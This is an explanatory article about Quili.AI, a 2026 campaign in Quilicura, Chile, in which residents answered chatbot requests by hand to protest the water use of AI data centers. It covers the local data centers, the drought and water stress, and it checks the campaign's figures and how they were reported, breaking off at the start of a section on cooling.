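# Quili.AI: the human-run chatbot in Chile that protested the water use of AI data centers

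## Quilicura, its data centers and the drought

On Saturday 31 January 2026, about 50 residents of Quilicura, a municipality on the edge of Santiago, Chile, spent 12 hours answering requests by hand on Quili.AI, a website that worked like a chatbot but used no AI. The organizers counted more than 25,000 requests from around the world, according to *A chatbot entirely powered by humans, not artificial intelligence?*, an Associated Press report in the San Mateo Daily Journal. They wanted to draw attention to the water that data centers use to run AI. Quilicura has more data centers than most places its size.

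### The municipality

Quilicura lies at the northwestern edge of the Santiago metropolitan region, about 16 kilometers from the center of the capital, according to *Chile*, a Rest of World article by Urquieta and Dib (2024). Latin American Post's *The Fight Over Water, Power, and the Future of AI*, based on reporting by the news agency EFE, reports that Quilicura has 275,000 residents and a protected wetland that extends among the houses. Quilicura's water comes from the Maipo basin (the Maipo River, its tributaries and the groundwater beneath them), which supplies most of the Santiago region.

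Google's data center stands in a part of Quilicura filled with factories and warehouses, and has no sign or logo. *Chile Aims to Become a Latin American Hub for Data Storage* (2025), by the news agency IPS, describes a fence, guards, huge water tanks and a visible plume of vapor at the site.

Places like Quilicura attract data centers because they have land, fiber-optic cable and access to the power grid, according to Latin American Post. Paz Peña, a researcher who follows the industry, gave EFE another reason: industrial parks tend to be built where poorer residents are used to living in a "sacrifice zone", the Chilean term for a district that takes the dirtiest industries. In an environmental filing of December 2014, Google's local support company gave the roads and the access to water and electricity as its reasons for choosing the area. *US Tech Giants Building Dozens of Data Centers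 In Chile* (2024), a fuller copy of the Rest of World article published by Wildcats and Black Sheep, quotes the filing.

Operators also want to be near their users. In *How Chile embodies AI's no-win politics* (Mozur, 2025), the head of Amazon's cloud business in Chile said that data centers nearly 680 miles from Santiago might have internet lag. In 2024 Sebastián Howard, an official at the science ministry, learned that companies were planning 30 more data centers within four years, nearly all around the capital. Howard thought Santiago lacked the energy and, above all, the water for them.

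### What companies built, and when

A data center is a building full of servers, the computers that store data and run online services. Messaging, video, email, bank and hospital records, and cash machines all rely on data centers. Servers give off heat, so the building needs a cooling system, which may use water, air, refrigerant or a mix of these.

The most complete chronology for Quilicura is in *Los costos de estar conectados*, by Rodrigo Vallejos Calderón, an opponent who was then a law student and a member of the local group Resistencia Socioambiental Quilicura. He writes that the technology company Sonda came first, in 2012, using a relevance inquiry, in which a developer asks the environmental authority whether a project needs an assessment. Google did the same in 2013. That date fits the company's own account in *Our first data center in Latin America*, which dates the announcement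 of its plan to September 2012 and the center's full operation to January 2015.

After a gap of several years, two approvals followed in 2021 for Ascenty, a Brazilian company, according to Vallejos Calderón. The government's investment agency, InvestChile, says Ascenty opened its first Santiago data center in 2020, a year before those approvals. The two dates may refer to different stages of the same campus. With a third building added since, that campus can supply 42 megawatts (MW) of electrical power to computers. Ascenty also has permission for two more buildings 700 meters away, due in 2027 and 2028, with a combined capacity of 150 MW.

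Microsoft announced its Chilean investment in December 2020 and filed for a Quilicura data center in December 2021. The environmental authority approved it in early 2023, and Microsoft expected it to be fully working in 2026. It is unclear whether it is already running. In June 2025, Microsoft opened a "cloud region" in Santiago with three sites, each containing at least one data center. IPS does not name the sites, and Latin American Post still lists the Quilicura building as pending.

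More data centers are planned or under construction in Quilicura. In August 2025, the network company Cirion was finishing one called SAN 2, according to The Standard CIO (2025). Ascenty wants to spend US$140 million converting industrial warehouses into a "Data Hall Quilicura" with six data rooms and 21 chillers, according to BNamericas' *Ascenty starts environmental approval process for new Chile datacenter*. Chile's environmental assessment agency, the Servicio de Evaluación Ambiental (2025), sent that project to other state bodies for review in December 2024.

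### Sixteen data centers, but where?

Coverage of the protest often said that 16 data centers had been approved since 2012. The magazine Fast Company wrote that Quilicura is on the edge of Santiago, "which is becoming a data center hub", and that the 16 had been approved "there", which could mean either Santiago or Quilicura. Briefly's *How a unique 'chatbot' is helping a small Chile community push back* wrongly attributes all 16 to Quilicura in its summary.

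Gabriel Boric, then Chile's president, said publicly that the country had 22 data centers, according to a Rest of World article reposted by Wildcats and Black Sheep. The article places 16 of them, approved since 2012, in Santiago's metropolitan area. Latin American Post reports at least five in operation in Quilicura alone, with two more to come. The operators named above add up to five only if each of Ascenty's buildings is counted separately.

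Global Voices' *The human cost of the data center push in Latin America* (2026) reports six data center projects in Chile in 2017 and 66 in 2026. The 66 very probably include data centers that have not been built yet, since Latin American Post reports 33 in operation and 34 seeking approval, a total of 67. IPS counted 38 in operation in September 2025.

Capacity is a better guide to size. Chile had 166 MW in operation, according to InvestChile's *Chile hosts 15% of all data centers in Latin America* (2026), making it the region's third-largest market. Some of the world's largest data centers need more than 100 MW each, so two of them would need more power than all the data centers now running in Chile. By the same figures, Ascenty's existing campus has about a quarter of Chile's capacity, and its two new buildings would nearly double the national total.

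### How much of the work is AI?

In the early 2010s, Quilicura had Sonda's building and Google's plans for a data center, which opened more than seven years before ChatGPT launched. The campaign's description of the municipality as home to one of the biggest clusters of AI data centers, dating back to that period, therefore cannot be right as it stands. No operator there is known to have disclosed what share of its computing serves AI.

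Ignacio Larraín, vice-president of the Chilean data center association, says in *Los «cerebros» de la IA* (Ferrada, 2026) that telecommunications firms and some banks owned most of the country's data centers before his company began operating. New operators arrived from 2020–2022 onward. As late as September 2025, Andrés Díaz, an engineering professor at Diego Portales University, told IPS that Chile might "in the future" host infrastructure for training large AI models.

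But AI also needs computing to answer users' requests, not just for training. A general-purpose cloud data center can do this work alongside email and video storage without outsiders knowing how much of its computing goes to each. Some of Quilicura's water surely cools computers running AI, but how much is unknown, and the protest's slogan about AI's thirst covers a good deal of computing that has nothing to do with chatbots.

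### Withdrawal, consumption and water rights

Arguments about data centers and water go wrong most often because people compare numbers that measure different things.

Water withdrawal is all the water someone takes from a river, well or pipe. Water consumption is the part that does not return, mostly because it evaporates. A hydroelectric plant withdraws enormous volumes but consumes almost none, because the water returns to the river below the turbines. Boisier, Alvarez-Garreton and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Increasing water stress in Chile revealed by novel datasets of water availability* that about 23% of the water Chilean farmers withdraw for irrigation seeps back into the system, while the rest evaporates from the soil or through the crops. A data center that cools by evaporation consumes much of the water it withdraws, while one that circulates the same liquid in a closed loop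 consumes little.

In Chile, a water right is a legal entitlement to take water up to a stated flow, and it doesn't record how much the holder uses. Google's right in Quilicura allows 50 liters per second, and the company says it uses far less. Nationally, Boisier and colleagues put allocated rights for consumptive uses at about 1,000 cubic meters per second, roughly double their estimate of what Chile actually consumes. They also criticize the system because the rights don't account for a drying climate. An owner can hold a right to water that is no longer available during a dry decade.

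### The drought

Central Chile, home to about 70% of the country's people, has been short of rain since 2010, a dry spell researchers call the megadrought. Its early years already made it the longest and most widespread dry period since the mid-twentieth century, according to the Chilean climate research center CR2 (2018). The average rainfall deficit was largest in the semi-arid Norte Chico, north of Santiago, and stayed above 30% as far south as the Araucanía region.

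The megadrought stands out for its length and extent, although single years have been worse. In 1968 many weather stations in central Chile recorded deficits of more than 60%, but that drought largely spared the country south of the Maule region. The megadrought also had extreme years, from 2019 to 2021, when native forests partly collapsed. IGP's *Hyperdroughts in central Chile*, a summary by Peru's geophysical institute of research by Garreaud, Boisier and colleagues (2025), puts the rainfall deficits of such years at three to four times those of a moderate drought. Extreme years are already twice as common as in the twentieth century, and the researchers expect their number to double again in the coming decades. Around the time of the protest, experts said the drought had helped deadly wildfires to spread, according to The Star's *A chatbot entirely powered by humans, not artificial intelligence?*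 (2026).

Climate researchers attribute the lack of rain to both natural climate variation and human-made climate change, with climate change the larger factor over the long term. They base this on comparisons of weather records with global climate models. When modelers include the observed changes in greenhouse gases and stratospheric ozone, simulated rainfall drops over the South Pacific and the parts of Chile that have dried. The real decline is somewhat larger than the simulated one. Boisier and colleagues suggest that natural variation over decades added to it, or that the region is more sensitive than in the average model.

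### Did data centers help cause it?

The campaign wrote that data centers' heavy water use, "coupled with an ongoing climate crisis", is why Chile faces a severe drought. Taken literally, this is false. The drought is a shortage of rain along about a thousand kilometers of the country, which cooling systems in one municipality cannot have caused. It also began in 2010, two years before Sonda's project and five years before Google's center opened.

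There is a better version of the claim. People run short of water when they use a lot compared with what nature supplies, and demand is half of that comparison. Boisier and colleagues measure it with a water stress index:

water stress = water consumption ÷ water availability

Availability here means rainfall minus what would evaporate or pass through plants under near-natural conditions. A basin is under high stress above 40% and extreme stress above 70%, when people start to use water that the rivers need. The Maipo basin passed 40% in the 1960s, a decade that ended with an intense drought, and then fell back. It reached the extreme level in 2010–2020.

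During the megadrought, water stress came mainly from reduced supply, and high demand made it worse. Over the longer term, between 1960–1990 and 1990–2020, stress in central Chile rose mostly because people consumed more water. A data center that evaporates water in a stressed basin adds to that consumption when water is already scarce, which is harmful even if the data center did not cause the drought.

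Many water users contribute to the depletion. Farming, forestry and other land uses account for nearly three-quarters of Chile's water consumption, and irrigated crops account for most of that. Boisier and colleagues also list drinking water, energy, mining, manufacturing and livestock, but they do not give data centers a separate category. The national shares could hide a local problem, because a sector that uses little of Chile's water can still be the main user in one municipality. Vallejos Calderón reports that wells near Caupolicán Street in Quilicura have dropped over a decade and that households there now depend on water trucks, and he blames the data centers. They may well have contributed, but water tables have been falling in the major basins across central Chile, including in places with few or no data centers, so the drop in Quilicura's wells is not enough to identify the cause.

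### Where the year 2040 comes from

The campaign also wrote that the drought is "expected to last until 2040". The Rest of World article of May 2024, published more than a year and a half before the protest, uses the same words without citing a source. No climate study cited here makes such a forecast.

The claim of a "drought until 2040" may come from a projection of water stress. In 2015 the World Resources Institute, an American research organization, projected that Chile would be the only Latin American country with extremely high water stress in 2040. Chilean water specialists still repeat this finding, for example in *Situación actual y proyecciones del trabajo en materia de eficiencia hídrica productiva* (Díaz Moya, 2025). Someone could easily have turned "extreme water stress by 2040" into "drought until 2040", though nobody has shown that this happened. The projection compares water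 demand with supply in a given year and is not a forecast of when a dry spell will end.

A researcher quoted in La Discusión's *Cambio climático aumenta incertidumbre sobre cuándo terminará la mega sequía* supposed that the drought would last less than 20 years, which would put its end before 2030, but stressed that the many variables involved, including El Niño and La Niña, make this hard to predict. Scientists disagree on whether the drought is over. Boisier and colleagues date it from 2010 to 2022, while the Swiss research institute WSL (2025) described a fifteen-year megadrought as ongoing.

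Central Chile could lose anywhere from less than 10% to more than 30% of its rainfall by the end of the century, depending on how much the world cuts emissions and how sensitive the region proves to be. With a loss of more than 30%, the conditions of the 2010s would become the normal climate. Boisier and colleagues project that, with high emissions, the Maipo basin will face high to extreme water stress by mid-century, even if water use there does not increase.

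## How residents answered the requests

Visitors to Quili.AI typed messages on a web page, as they would with ChatGPT. On 31 January, each message went to a community center in Quilicura, where a volunteer replied on a laptop, or someone drew a picture if the visitor had asked for one.

### A sloth and a fried pastry

An Associated Press reporter asked for an image of a sloth playing in the snow. ChatGPT or Google's Gemini would have made one almost at once. Someone at Quili.AI first replied in Spanish, asking the reporter to wait a few moments and saying that a human was responding. About 10 minutes later, the reporter received a pencil sketch of a cartoonish sloth in a heap of snowballs, about to throw one. The reporter asked who had drawn it and learned that the artist was a local youth helping with illustrations.

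That request probably took two people, one to type and one to draw. Nobody has described how it passed between them, but the organizers had gathered everyone in one place, so the volunteer at the laptop could have just asked the illustrator. Most of the 10 minutes must have been spent drawing or waiting for the illustrator to be free.

The reporter noted that residents answered quickly when they could draw on knowledge of their own culture, as with a request for a recipe for sopaipillas, a Chilean fried pastry. Volunteers who did not know an answer walked around the room to see if someone else did. If nobody knew, they could say so, according to Lorena Antiman of Corporación NGEN, the environmental group that led the project.

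SiliconANGLE's *Chilean community draws on human intelligence to highlight AI’s excessive thirst* (2026), published four days before the event, reported that residents would answer from experience, cultural knowledge and common sense, without using Google. It is unknown whether they all did so.

El Cronista's *Un pueblo de Chile protege su agua de la IA* reported that the chatbot would run for 24 hours without servers, cloud computing or cooling systems. That cannot be literally true, because any website needs a server, and the organizers' page plays its videos through Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company. The residents replaced the language model, which does the heavy computing in a chatbot. Passing typed messages between a visitor and a laptop still takes some computing, but very little by comparison.

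### Who answered, and what people asked

NGEN recruited local artists, teachers and other residents, according to Briefly. Noticias Ambientales' *A Chilean town replaces artificial intelligence for a day* lists a nurse, a football expert, a trilingual translator, teenagers who managed social media and older people who shared family recipes. A watercolorist named Ricardo also took part. Requests came from countries including Japan and Finland, but it is unclear how many answers were in a language other than Spanish.

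Volunteers took turns at the laptops, and some worked in pairs. Photographs in the Associated Press report show Andrea Saavedra going through requests with Rose Marie Pilgrim Mellis in one and with Jorge Reyes in another. Others show Antiman at a teaching session about prompts on the day of the event.

Noticias Ambientales reports that each resident answered for eight hours without a break. Over a 12-hour day, about 33 of 50 people would then be working at any one time.

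*QUILI.AI*, the results page from the organizers Fundación Avina and Corporación NGEN, shows five of the requests, including the sloth. One visitor wanted the residents' best cake recipe. Another asked why hot dog buns come in packs of 8 and sausages in packs of 12, and a third asked how to keep a hand from falling asleep during video games. The fifth introduced a dog, "a good boy", and asked for a drawing of him. People also wanted cat drawings, parenting advice and help with emotional worries, according to Noticias Ambientales. One person asked "how to meet an emotionally responsible Latino in Europe", and others asked about trips to the beach city of Viña del Mar or to Cajón del Maipo, the Maipo River's canyon in the Andes.

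The published examples are a selection that suits the campaign. Antiman told the Associated Press that the project did not reject the "incredibly valuable" uses of AI and that its concern was "casual prompting". The request for a sloth in the snow is an example of such casual use.

### The water estimate

Before the event, SiliconANGLE reported that Quili.AI would also estimate how much water a conventional chatbot would have used to answer each request. El Cronista added that users would see how much water they had saved by choosing a human answer.

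Both articles describe the planned display. The Associated Press reporter who used the site that day described the message in Spanish, the drawing and the exchange about the illustrator, but did not mention a water figure. The display may still have worked as planned, since the reporter may not have described everything on the page. Tombras, the advertising agency behind the campaign, later put the total saving at 12,500 liters in *Quili.ai*, or half a liter for each of 25,000 requests. That total depends on the number of requests and on what the organizers counted as a request.

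### Counts that differ

The Associated Press reported about 50 residents, and Noticias Ambientales reported more than 50. Fundación Avina and Corporación NGEN write that "more than 40 people" answered. These figures may all be correct for the same day, since one count might include helpers who drew, translated or carried questions around the room, while another might include only the people who answered.

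The number of requests grew while journalists were covering the event. The Gentle Light's *Human-operated chatbot highlights data center water use in Chile*, apparently a summary of an early Associated Press version, reports more than 20,000 requests. Later versions report more than 25,000, and one mentions that more were still coming in. The organizers' results page, published after the event, also gives "more than 25,000", so either few requests followed or the organizers didn't update the figure.

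The organizers report visitors from 68 countries, and Tombras reports 78. The list under the organizers' figure has only 57 entries, including Hong Kong and Puerto Rico, which are not countries. The list may be only a sample. Neither source explains how it determined visitors' locations.

Noticias Ambientales reported that the average chat lasted 12 minutes and 40 seconds. The organizers put it at about 11 minutes, though their page prints the figure as "11’ 4", which seems to be missing a digit or a unit.

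The protest also lasted half as long as advertised. SiliconANGLE wrote that residents would be available for "exactly 24 hours" from 8 a.m. US Eastern time, which in January is 10 a.m. in Quilicura. The organizers' page lists the hours as 8 AM to 8 PM, with no time zone. Nobody has explained the change. It may only be that "a day" meant 24 hours in the announcement and a long working day to the residents.

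### Could 50 people answer 25,000 requests?

Suppose that all 50 worked for the full 12 hours and never stopped. Together they had

50 people × 12 hours × 60 minutes = 36,000 person-minutes

which leaves 1.44 minutes, or 86 seconds, for each of 25,000 requests. In that time a volunteer had to read the message, think, perhaps ask around, and type a reply. For a quick question this is feasible. For a drawing it is hopeless.

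If each volunteer handled one chat at a time and chats averaged 11 minutes, 36,000 minutes of volunteer time would be enough for only about 3,300 chats. Less generous assumptions drawn from the published figures reduce that number further.

| People | Hours each | Average chat | Time per request, if 25,000 | Chats possible, one at a time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 11 min | 86 seconds | about 3,300 |
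| 50 | 12 | 12 min 40 s | 86 seconds | about 2,800 |
| 40 | 12 | 11 min | 69 seconds | about 2,600 |
| 50 | 8 | 12 min 40 s | 58 seconds | about 1,900 |

Pairs at a shared laptop would lower all of these again, as would anyone who spent the day drawing.

Noticias Ambientales reports an average of 40 interactions per resident. Forty chats of 12 minutes and 40 seconds would take almost eight and a half hours, close to the eight-hour stint in the same article, so these interactions appear to be whole chats held one after another. At that rate, 50 people would have held about 2,000 chats. The article also gives a total of 25,000 "interactions", but the word cannot have the same meaning there, because 25,000 interactions at 40 per person would have required 625 residents.

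The most likely explanation is that the 25,000 are individual messages, with several in each chat. Across 2,000 chats, that is 12 or 13 messages per chat, or about one a minute. People do write to each other at that rate, especially if the total includes greetings, thanks and follow-up questions. The rate would be even easier to reach if the total also included the residents' replies. The organizers' page fits this reading, since it gives the number of prompts separately from the average length of a chat.

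Some volunteers may have held several chats at once, but this cannot explain the whole gap. The person at the keyboard could have answered somebody else while the illustrator drew the sloth, and an average of 11 minutes may include a lot of waiting. But if 25,000 separate chats had lasted 11 minutes each, about 380 would have been open at any given moment. Each of the 50 volunteers would have had to handle seven or eight chats at once all day, with nobody stopping to draw, eat or walk around the room.

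Many requests may also have gone unanswered. Fundación Avina and Corporación NGEN write that residents "managed to answer" more than 25,000 prompts, but Tombras, which worked on the same campaign, says more than 25,000 were "received". The Associated Press used "fielded", which could mean either. If the 25,000 were all separate requests and residents handled them one at a time, at least 87% of the people who wrote in got no reply. That share seems too high, because a reporter who asked for a picture of a sloth that day got one in 10 minutes, though organizers may have given the reporter priority.

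The sources best support counting the 25,000 requests as individual messages, because that makes the total consistent with the 40 interactions and the length of the chats. Some chats probably also overlapped, and some requests probably went unanswered. A fair estimate is that the 50 people in the room held 2,000 to 3,000 conversations, or more if they handled several at a time. The claim that residents answered all 25,000 requests remains unproven. No log of the chats is public, and one with time stamps would show whether the claim is true.

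### Speed, uncertainty and local knowledge

For Antiman, the slowness was part of the design. She told the Associated Press that Quili.AI was about recognizing that "not every question needs" an instant answer. A person who waited 10 minutes for a cartoon sloth had time to consider whether they needed it. But the wait may not have deterred anyone. Thousands of messages arrived, and many of the senders presumably wrote because the idea amused them and would not otherwise have used a chatbot that day.

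She also wanted residents to be comfortable not knowing an answer. They could admit it, offer a perspective, or reply "with curiosity rather than certainty". Language models can also decline to answer, but they often give a fluent guess instead, and the user may not be able to tell. When a volunteer crossed the room to ask a nurse or a football expert, that person could explain how they knew the answer.

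The residents were strongest on requests that drew on local knowledge, such as those about sopaipillas and where to go near Santiago. The request about hot dog buns needed no local knowledge. In Noticias Ambientales, Antiman advised that it is now probably better to ask a neighbor than an AI for a cake recipe. But most of the people writing in were not neighbors of the Quilicura residents, and a chatbot can supply a decent cake recipe in seconds.

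Noticias Ambientales concluded that the day had shown collective intelligence to be irreplaceable, and that the conversations were longer and deeper than usual with automated systems. The claim about length is plausible because people type and draw slowly. Nobody has published a comparison of depth or assessed whether the answers were right. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, had told SiliconANGLE beforehand that human intelligence could replace AI in some situations, but that "it all depends on the quality of the responses".

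In assessing the day, Antiman focused more on the volunteers than on their answers. She called it "a disconnection that generated connection" and said people had gone back to helping each other.

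## Who made the campaign and how it spread

Antiman speaks for Corporación NGEN, a local group that restores Quilicura's natural heritage and teaches people about it. NGEN ran Quili.AI with Fundación Avina, a Latin American foundation. The advertising agency Tombras and the production company argentinacine also worked on it, though many people who read about the day would not have learned that.

### The groups that defend the wetland

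In *Una reflexión sobre lo vivo* (2026), the artist Tanguy Pitavy describes NGEN's work shortly before the campaign. He spent September to November 2025 in Santiago on a French Institute grant, studying Quilicura's wetlands, and worked with two local groups, NGEN and Resistencia Socioambiental Quilicura (RSQ). Both run education sessions in schools and organize talks, walks and photography days. Pitavy helped NGEN paint a mural at a local secondary school. NGEN has also spoken out about polluted canal water and factory fires that release toxic particles, but the people responsible have so far faced no consequences.

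RSQ worked to get legal protection for the wetlands. Under Law 21.202, in force since December 2020, a municipality can ask the environment ministry to protect an urban wetland by sending a file that proves the ground is wetland, mainly from the plants that grow there. Biologists and photographers catalogued Quilicura's plants and animals, including 86 species of birds. The groups then had to persuade the municipality to apply, while the landowners hoped to build. In May 2025 parts of the wetlands gained protection, but the canal that feeds them did not. Pitavy names RSQ as the active group and credits "the collectives" with the file, so NGEN may have helped.

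RSQ also opposes specific data centers. Its member Vallejos Calderón has filed citizen observations (formal comments in an environmental assessment) on Microsoft's data center since 2022, according to NextBillion's *U.S. Tech Giants Are Building Dozens of Data Centers in Chile* (2024). Latin American Post reported that he told EFE the aquifers under Google's data center connect to the wetland, which he said had been drying for a decade. *Data centers as centers of conflict*, an article in the journal Controversia, presents RSQ as one of two Chilean movements against very large data centers.

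Pitavy invited Vallejos Calderón to present RSQ's work at the French Institute alongside Antiman and Germán Salazar, who presented NGEN's. He describes disagreement within the groups over whether they could ever reach an agreement with Google, but he doesn't treat RSQ as the group that fights and NGEN as the one that teaches. Google had planted a community garden in Quilicura some years earlier, and it died for lack of care.

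Pitavy's work with both groups during his stay led to a painting on three movable boards, which now serves as a visual aid at events defending the wetlands. One board shows Google's data center as a monstrous machine. On another, activists hold up Law 21.202 among water birds and coypus, which are large rodents. The painting was first shown at the end of November 2025. Quili.AI followed two months later, and the campaign's website did not name Google or any other company.

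### The foundation and the agency

In Chile, Avina tries to get leaders from government, business and civil society to work together, according to WiConnect's *Fundación Avina Chile*. A campaign that asks people to use AI more carefully and accuses no company fits that approach, whether or not Avina asked for one.

D&AD, a British organization that gives awards for design and advertising, lists NGEN and Avina as the clients for Quili.AI and argentinacine as the production company. The listing does not establish who paid, since agencies often work for charities at a discount or for free to win prizes and improve their portfolios. It is also unclear who had the idea. El Cronista credits NGEN with developing the platform, while Tombras presents the campaign among its own work.

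In August 2024, the American agency Tombras announced that it had bought Niña, a creative agency in Buenos Aires, in its first expansion outside the United States (Tombras, 2024). The Buenos Aires office later opened a media services unit, aimed first at southern South America, according to El Cronista's *La agencia estadounidense Tombras abre su servicio de medios*. The office's location probably helps explain why so much of the Spanish-language publicity for a protest in Chile appeared in Argentina.

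Tombras has also made an advertising campaign with Google's AI model Gemini. Google's *Creating the impossible ad with AI* describes how the agency put a digital billboard on a truck for PODS, a moving and storage company, and drove it through 299 New York neighborhoods in 29 hours. The text changed with the location. Gemini turned thousands of documents into a 27-page brief, cut it to three pages at the team's request, and wrote 6,000 lines of copy. People chose at least five lines for each neighborhood, or at least about 1,500 in total, so as many as three-quarters of Gemini's lines may never have appeared on the truck.

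Tombras now uses Gemini to prepare briefs and creative work for clients across its portfolio, according to Google. It is not known whether the agency did so for Quili.AI. Heavy use of AI does not contradict the campaign, which accepts useful AI and objects to thoughtless use. But it raises the question of who decides which uses are thoughtless, since generating thousands of spare slogans for a moving company is not obviously a better use of water than asking a chatbot for a sloth in the snow. Readers of the coverage might also have wanted to know that the agency behind a campaign about water in Quilicura has worked with Google, which runs the municipality's best-known data center.

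### What the organizers asked for

In a statement to the Associated Press, Antiman said the goal was to show "the hidden water footprint behind AI prompting" and encourage more responsible use. The organizers told Fast Company, as quoted by Briefly, that they were inviting people "to have a day without AI". They called the human alternative "analog intelligence". El Cronista described the event as a pause and reported that the organizers insisted it was not anti-AI.

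As an example of careless use, they cited a trend for AI-generated self-portraits, which they said had consumed more than 200 million liters of water in under a week. SiliconANGLE compared that with a week's use in a city of 125,000 people, and El Cronista with a month's use in a small city. Both comparisons can be true, since the first implies about 230 liters per person per day, and at that rate the water would last a city of 29,000 for a month. SiliconANGLE attributes the estimate to NGEN, while El Cronista gives no source, and neither explains how it was calculated.

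The organizers say on their website that someone making funny images in New York or Berlin can affect the water supply in Quilicura. This is the campaign's central claim, and it is true only if such requests use a meaningful amount of water and some of that water comes from the Maipo basin. A user in Berlin cannot easily find out where a request goes.

The campaign also had a message for governments. Before the event, El Cronista reported that the project sought a dialogue with local authorities and policymakers about clearer environmental standards for data centers in the Maipo basin and elsewhere, and SiliconANGLE also mentioned the standards. The Associated Press story does not mention them, and neither do the results that the organizers and Tombras published afterwards. By then the campaign was about how people use AI and no longer included the demand that a ministry or municipality could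 have acted on.

### Protest or awareness campaign?

It is reasonable to call the day a protest. Quilicura residents spent a Saturday publicly objecting to AI's water use by doing a chatbot's work themselves. The group behind them had experience from years of local disputes, and it asked for clearer environmental standards. The Chilean news outlet The Clinic reported in a headline that residents had "switched off" AI to curb uncontrolled water use, which makes the day sound like a strike.

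Unlike most protests, Quili.AI had no obvious opponent who could give in. The campaign accuses no company on its website, and its appeal is mostly to users abroad. The volunteers sat in a community center, where they disrupted no one. An advertising agency supplied the photographs and put the results in its portfolio. Digital Watch's *Chilean community runs human-powered 'chatbot' to spotlight AI's environmental costs* treats the event as a demonstration meant to raise awareness.

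"Awareness campaign" describes Quili.AI's design better than "protest" does. "Protest" is fair if it only means a public objection, but residents did not confront Google or Microsoft that day. RSQ's filings against Microsoft's data center are much closer to a confrontation, and they attract far less attention abroad.

### How the story traveled

Press coverage began before the event. SiliconANGLE published its article on 27 January, the Chilean broadcaster BioBioChile followed on 29 January, and Fast Company and the advertising trade magazine Ad Age also announced the event in advance. SiliconANGLE and El Cronista must have worked from the same press material. Both write that residents would draw on lived experience and cultural knowledge, cite the figure of 200 million liters, and claim that human answers don't need a single drop of water, and neither mentions Tombras.

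The wording changed slightly as the material passed from one outlet to another. El Cronista wrote that one large data center in Chile "can require" 1 to 3 million liters a day with traditional cooling. SiliconANGLE made the much stronger claim that a large data center "typically consumes" this amount, without mentioning the cooling system or Chile.

The Associated Press story did the most to spread the news. Its reporter tried the website and got an answer, which the advance articles could not include. The campaign supplied the pictures from the community center, captioned "Quili.AI headquarters". Jota Velasquez took them for Tombras, and the Associated Press distributed them to its customers with that credit. One version of the story also has a picture of clouds over the Andes, taken by the agency's own photographer in June 2024. News agencies often distribute photographs supplied by organizers,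 and the Associated Press credited these honestly. But Tombras's name appears nowhere else in the story, and few readers look at photo credits.

Newspapers and broadcasters then reprinted the story. It ran in Newsday, a New York newspaper, and on the website of a California talk-radio station, and the Bulgarian news agency BTA carried the pictures as a set called *AI Chile Community Chatbot* (2026). These are all copies of one report rather than independent coverage.

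Two of the six press items listed on the organizers' website appeared in sections for advertisers' content. One ran in Forbes Argentina under the BrandVoice label, which Forbes uses for articles that companies pay to publish. The other ran in Brand Studio, where the Buenos Aires newspaper Clarín puts content made for advertisers. Somebody very probably paid for both, although a publisher can also give such space to a charity. Neither the payer nor the price is public.

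The Forbes item's headline, about a town that becomes AI for a day to save its water, is nearly the campaign's own slogan. Tombras quotes it in English and credits it only to "Forbes", so a reader would assume that a journalist at the American magazine wrote it.

The campaign also won a Wood Pencil, an entry-level award from D&AD. The award is a distinction in advertising because most entries win nothing. Juries give it for the quality of the creative work, so it is not evidence that the campaign's figures are right or that anyone used less water.

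### What "reach" measures

The organizers put the global reach at 71.6 million in one day, and Tombras puts it at 76.1 million. The two numbers have the same digits in a different order, so one is probably a typo. On the same web page, the organizers also claim that the initiative "managed to reach" more than 1 billion people, but they don't give a time period or explain how this figure relates to the 71.6 million.

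In advertising, reach is the number of different people who had at least one chance to see something. Measuring it properly takes a survey or data on individual users. For press coverage, publicists often add up the audiences of every outlet that ran the story. This total includes people who visited a news site that week but never saw the article, and it counts people twice if they follow two of the outlets. A story that a news agency sends to hundreds of customers can easily produce a total of a billion. Taken literally, a claimed reach of a billion would mean that about one person in eight on Earth came across Quili.AI.

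The number of requests suggests that the campaign's reach was much larger than the interest in using the site. If 71.6 million people came across the campaign, the site received about one request for every 2,900 of them. By a rough estimate, 50 people could have managed 2,000 to 3,000 conversations, or one for every 24,000 to 36,000 people reached. The comparison is a little unfair, because the site was open for only 12 hours and many people must have read about it after it closed.

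### Effects beyond reach

For the PODS truck, Google reported that visits to the moving company's website rose 60%, and requests for quotes rose 33% in the New York area. The published results for Quili.AI don't include what people did afterwards. They give the number of requests, the length of the chats and the number of countries, all of which describe the day itself. The 12,500 liters "saved" are the closest they come to showing an effect, but that total assumes that every message would otherwise have gone to an AI model.

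Asking visitors a month later whether they used chatbots less would have been more informative than any reach figure. Even a clear drop in use would not show whether Quilicura gained any water. Mueller, the analyst at Constellation Research, raised a similar concern before the event. He supported the residents but told SiliconANGLE that Quili.AI was in some ways like buying carbon credits to offset a flight, and wondered whether it could "inspire something more permanent".

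The Clinic reported a study in which most Chileans valued AI while others believed it was making the water crisis worse. In June 2026, the polling company Ipsos found that 60% of respondents in Chile saw more advantages than drawbacks in AI, though 50% said it made them nervous, according to Radio Nuevo Mundo's *Ipsos* (2026). In the same poll, 79% wanted companies to disclose when their products and services use AI. Given these views, the campaign's "not anti-AI" message was sensible, and a demand that operators publish their water use might also have been popular. The surveys don't show whether Quili.AI changed anyone's mind. Measuring that would require asking the same questions before and after January and separating the campaign's effect from that of everything else Chileans heard about AI.

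The Associated Press story reports Google's existing position. The company has called its Quilicura data center the "most energy efficient in Latin America" and points to its spending on wetland restoration and irrigation projects in the Maipo basin. The efficiency claim does not address the complaint about water, because data centers can save electricity on cooling by evaporating water.

The municipality may be the easiest authority for NGEN to influence. Pitavy found its positions ambiguous, but he also describes a dispute over the Las Cruces stream, which feeds the wetlands. The state waterworks service cleared the channel with heavy machines to prevent floods, and weavers objected because the machines destroyed the totora reeds they work with. The municipality mediated between the two, and workers cleared the stream by hand instead.

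## How data centers in Quilicura are cooled and how much water they take

Google's data center in Quilicura consumed 461 million liters of water in 2024. Ascenty's first two buildings in the same municipality need about 600,000 liters a year, little more than a thousandth as much. Most of the difference comes from how each company gets rid of heat, though Google's center probably also does more computing.

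### How evaporation removes heat

A server turns nearly all of its electricity into heat. A rack of servers that draws 10 kilowatts warms a room as much as 10 kilowatts of electric heaters, and the chips slow down or fail unless something carries the heat away.

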